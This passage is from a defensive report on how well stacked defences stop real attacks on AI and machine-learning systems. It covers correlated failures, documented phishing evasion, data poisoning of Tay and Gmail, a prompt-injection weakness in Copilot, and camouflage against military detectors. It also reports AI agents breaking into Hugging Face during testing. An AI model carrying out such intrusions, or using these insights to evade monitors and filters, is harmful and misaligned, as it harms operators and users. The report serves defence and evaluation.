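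Isolation does little to stop jailbreaks, because the harm is in the answer. A chatbot can explain how to make a weapon without using a forbidden tool or departing from an approved plan. The developer can try to keep the knowledge out of the model or block the answer, but either way someone has to decide which text is dangerous.

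## How much do the defences add together against the attackers seen in practice?

Where no single defence comes with a guarantee, developers usually stack several imperfect ones and rely on each to catch some of what the others miss. Suppose a system has three defences, each of which lets through 10% of attacks. If they fail independently, the share of attacks that gets past all three is

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001

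or 0.1%. If every attack that beats one of them beats all three, the share stays at 10%, and the second and third defences add nothing.

Most systems are probably somewhere in between. The general formula is

0.1 × m₂ × m₃

where m₂ is the share of attacks past the first defence that also get past the second, and m₃ is the share of those that get past the third. If m₂ is 50% and m₃ is 80%, then 4% of attacks succeed. A developer who tests each defence separately would measure 10% three times and couldn't tell whether the combined figure was 0.1% or 4%.

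Even a few skilled attackers can make a large difference. Suppose 5% of attacks come from people who have worked out how to beat all three defences. If each defence still misses 10% of attacks overall, it must miss about 5.3% of the others. The total that gets through is then

0.05 + 0.95 × 0.053³ ≈ 0.0501

or 5%, which is 50 times the figure for independent failures. Even 0.1% is low only if the attacker has few attempts. Someone who can keep trying new attacks, each with that chance of success, has an even chance of getting through after about 700.

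Stacking defences also increases false positives. If three detectors independently flag 1% of harmless queries each, blocking every query that any of them flags would refuse about 29,700 of every million harmless queries. Blocking only queries that at least two detectors flag would reduce this to about 300, but let through 2.8% of attacks instead of 0.1%.

A defence also counts as a layer only against attacks it can affect. Checking a model's signature and deduplicating its training data do not stop jailbreaks, so a chatbot that uses both along with an output filter has only one layer against them, the filter.

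### Do defences fail together?

How independent two defences are depends partly on the attacker. In Cao's experiments, random dents rarely fooled both the camera and the lidar, but the optimised traffic cone always did. A test with random dents would therefore have made the pair look much safer than it was.

Defences can also fail together without an attacker. Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues (2022), in *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*, a study of military AI by the research organisation RAND, give the example of an Uber test car that killed a woman walking her bicycle across a road in Arizona in 2018. Two of the car's three sensor systems (camera, lidar and radar) failed to recognise her, so a majority vote would have failed too. The software also changed its classification of her at least six times in 5.6 seconds and discarded her earlier positions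 each time, so it had too little information to predict her path.

The same study shows how much an assumption of independence can matter. Zhang and colleagues assume that a detector's errors in different video frames are uncorrelated. On that assumption, if a pattern on a vehicle fools the detector in 99% of frames, the detector would still find the vehicle every 3.3 seconds on average at 30 frames a second, which is often enough to track it. But neighbouring frames are nearly identical, so a pattern that works from one angle might hide the vehicle for as long as the camera stays at that angle.

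Evidence from a system in everyday use is more encouraging. *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2023) describes Facebook's four-layer spam detector. The first layers block large-scale attacks, so few events reach the last one, where deep learning is most useful. Attackers must get past every layer, and the system doesn't respond immediately, so they may not learn what gave them away. This removes the kind of feedback that Feng and colleagues used to beat similarity monitors. Apruzzese and colleagues report that only a small portion of malicious activity gets through, and only with huge effort, though one of them worked for Facebook's owner, Meta.

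However, two layers aren't always enough. A phishing page, which imitates a real website to steal passwords, must get past two classifiers in Google Chrome, but Miao et al. (2023) report a complete bypass.

Researchers have rarely tested combined defences against people trying to beat the whole combination. The two most relevant recent results come from language models. Anthropic's probe and classifier worked better together than either alone in a test on saved attacks, but nobody had designed those attacks to beat the pair. Microsoft's agent system FIDES hides untrusted text from its main model, but it stopped every prompt injection in its test only when its policies were switched on. The policies are a different kind of layer because they still work when the model has been fooled. No one seems to have tested data profiling, multimodal training, monitoring and authentication together on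 one system.

### What documented attackers have done

Apruzzese and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports on AI failures, and found no incident that involved gradients. They found 100 evasive phishing pages among those a commercial detector was unsure about. Their slides give about 9,000 uncertain pages for July 2022, while other accounts of the study give 4,600. Most of the uncertain pages were unlike anything in the training data.

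According to PromptRiskDB's copy of MITRE's record, attackers most often changed the style of the company's name, a trick they used 25 times. They blurred the logo 23 times, cropped it 20 times and masked it three times. The full list of tricks adds up to 147, so some pages must have used more than one. The tricks got past the model built to detect imitations of known brands, but other components of the system still identified the pages.

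The table compares this case with other documented attacks. The last column is a judgement, because nobody has repeated these attacks with the defences in place.

| Case | What the attackers did | Which defence could have acted, and when |
|---|---|---|
| Phishing pages, 2022 | Altered the names and logos of known brands | Monitoring, when someone opened the page; multimodal training, if the model also read the page's text and address |
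| ID.me, an American identity-checking service | Used masks, wigs and pictures of other people to pass a selfie check | Monitoring, when the person submitted the selfie |
| Tay, 2016 | Taught a chatbot to be abusive by talking to it | Data profiling, before it learned from a message; monitoring, before it posted a reply |
| Gmail's spam filter | Reported large amounts of spam as legitimate | Data profiling, before the filter trained on the reports; monitoring, when groups of accounts reported together |
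| VirusTotal, 2020 | Uploaded many altered copies of one ransomware program | Data profiling, before detectors trained on the files |
| Hugging Face, 2026 | AI agents broke in with a dataset that ran code | Monitoring, while OpenAI was testing the agents; authentication afterwards, to check that models were unchanged |

In every case, only one or two of the four defences had a clear chance to act, so the calculation with three layers is often too optimistic. Supply chain authentication would not have helped with Tay, Gmail or VirusTotal, because the messages, reports and files came from the users who submitted them. It is much more useful against the impostors in recent attacks on software packages. Only monitoring could act against the companies accused of copying Claude.

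Data profiling would also have worked better in some of these cases than in others. A developer could have checked automatically whether the VirusTotal files still ran, but false reports to Gmail look just like real ones until someone compares the accounts that sent them.

Smith and Ingram argue that an attacker who can get into an AI system's computers will often find ordinary hacking more practical than a mathematical attack on the model. The Hugging Face break-in fits this argument. They also describe a 2025 vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot that could let documents the assistant consulted make it leak data. This was a weakness rather than a documented theft, and the documents might have come from an authentic source.

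The known cases probably overstate how crude attackers are, because crude attacks are easier to notice. Apruzzese's team examined phishing pages that the detector was uncertain about, so they would have missed any page that an attacker had optimised until the detector was confident it was harmless. On whether real attackers compute gradients, the team wrote in their slides that "we cannot prove it (yet)".

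Researchers usually measure the effort an attack takes by counting queries, which tends not to be how attackers measure it. In a 2021 contest to evade phishing detectors, the winning team needed 320 queries and the third-placed team 608, but the third-placed team submitted its solution first and the winners submitted last. Both teams relied on their knowledge of phishing instead of optimisation. Apruzzese and colleagues also reviewed 88 papers on adversarial machine learning from leading security conferences between 2019 and 2021. Only three gave a cost in dollars, and none counted people's time.

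Some phishing pages fool both the detector and the user, who is the last layer of defence. In *Do Users fall for Real Adversarial Phishing?*, Draganovic, Dambra and colleagues (2023) tested 126 people with pages that had evaded a real detector, and some of the pages tricked most of them. Attackers may still face a trade-off, because blurring or removing a logo to evade a detector might make a page less convincing to users. *From ML to LLM* also found that many artificially generated phishing pages got past both detectors and users. In that study, a detector based on a multimodal language model was more robust than three specialised models, though some pages still evaded it.

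### Hiding from military AI

Zhang and colleagues argue that attacks meant to hide objects from military AI are less dangerous than academic papers imply, because the attacks are hard to carry out and cheaper methods often work better. They tested attacks that an enemy might use to hide valuable equipment from cameras, imaging radar and communications interception.

For the camera test, Zhang and colleagues filmed a Jeep from a drone. Digital patterns reduced detection to almost zero on all three of their models. Printed patterns worked at low altitude but stopped working above about 100 feet (30 metres), where the camera could no longer capture them clearly. They estimate that a pattern would have to be at least as big as a football field to work at realistic distances, which is too big to put on a moving vehicle.

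In a radar simulation, adding a small metal reflector to each vehicle reduced the model's detection score from 57% to 32%, though a bright reflector would draw attention to the vehicle it was meant to hide. Retraining the model on vehicles with reflectors brought the score back to 56%. The study concludes that an attack may work only once if the defender discovers it and retrains the model. But an attack that hides an object produces no alert, so the defender may not discover it quickly.

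In the audio test, a model identified the speaker correctly in 82% of recordings. An optimised attack reduced this to 70%, adding static reduced it to 56%, and lowering the sampling rate reduced it to 32%. The optimised attack was at a slight disadvantage because it was designed to fool transcription software, not speaker identification.

One of the study's experiments weakens its claim that attackers need too much knowledge. An attacker who knew everything about a small image classifier reduced its accuracy from 73% to 8%, and one without its training data or design still reduced it to 18%. Zhang and colleagues also expected combined sensors to defeat most attacks, reasoning that attacks were limited to one kind of sensor. But Cao's traffic cone had already fooled a camera and a lidar together in 2021, although at much shorter distances than in aerial surveillance.

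The study covers only attempts to hide objects. It leaves out decoys, which waste analysts' time with false detections, and attackers who break into a network and alter the images directly. Omitting network attackers matters more now than it did when RAND published the study in December 2022. The digital version of the Jeep attack worked almost perfectly, so the main obstacle was physically getting the pattern into the image. An attacker inside the network wouldn't face that obstacle, and the agents that broke into Hugging Face in 2026 show that AI systems can now carry out serious intrusions. But military networks are presumably harder to enter than Hugging Face's, and Zhang and colleagues point out that an intruder could do more destructive things than alter images.

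AI agents could also make other attacks cheaper to prepare. Apruzzese and colleagues quote Konstantin Berlin, head of AI at the security company Sophos, who says that the expensive part is building a tool that produces varied attacks, not the optimisation. AI agents are increasingly good at writing such software. But they can't make a pattern the size of a football field easier to move, so RAND's argument is still strongest where the obstacle is physical.

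### What official guidance recommends

Governments recommend combining defences, but their guidance mostly describes good practice without measuring how well it works. In May 2025, the National Security Agency and other agencies from the US, Australia, New Zealand and the UK issued guidance on AI data security, which the Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025) also published. Its ten practices are mainly authentication and ordinary computer security, such as hashes, signatures, encryption and access controls. The agencies advise developers to keep a signed record of every change to their data, and to abort training if the database fails its certificate check. The list includes no figures for how many attacks any practice would stop.

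The agencies also want suppliers to certify that their data and models are free from known compromised data, though such a certificate does not cover compromises the supplier is unaware of.

The supply chain guidance that the Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025) published that October with agencies from seven other countries, and updated in March 2026, covers more of the four defences. It recommends that organisations:

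- quarantine, test and clean data from outside
- check hashes and signatures on data and models
- monitor a model's inputs and outputs.

It doesn't include multimodal training, but suggests training several models on different datasets and investigating when their results disagree.

This guidance acknowledges that checksums don't cover changes made before publication and that the effectiveness of security tools "can be hard to verify". It also describes one way layers can fail together. If an attacker has poisoned the historical data that an operator uses to judge a model's current behaviour, the comparison is invalid. The guidance gives no measurements to support its claim that prevention is often more effective than detection for data risks, and it names no incident to support its claim that adversaries are already poisoning training data.

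Two American documents suggest combining defences. NIST (2025) describes cleaning a dataset and then protecting the cleaned version with checks on its origin and integrity. The National Academies' *AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (2023), written for the US Air Force, considers it intractable to test a model for every possible backdoor trigger. It recommends making backdoor attacks hard to carry out and monitoring for the drop in performance that some of them are meant to cause.

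The UK's National Cyber Security Centre joined both 2025 documents, and the UK government published its own voluntary code of practice in January 2025. The code's 13 principles include securing the supply chain and monitoring a system's behaviour. An earlier review, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Cyber security risks to artificial intelligence* (2024), collected 23 case studies, some only theoretical, and noted that suitable real cases were scarce. The review also drew on interviews with five organisations in insurance, banking and media. Some didn't know they were using AI or that it created security risks, and the rest lacked the expertise to assess those risks.
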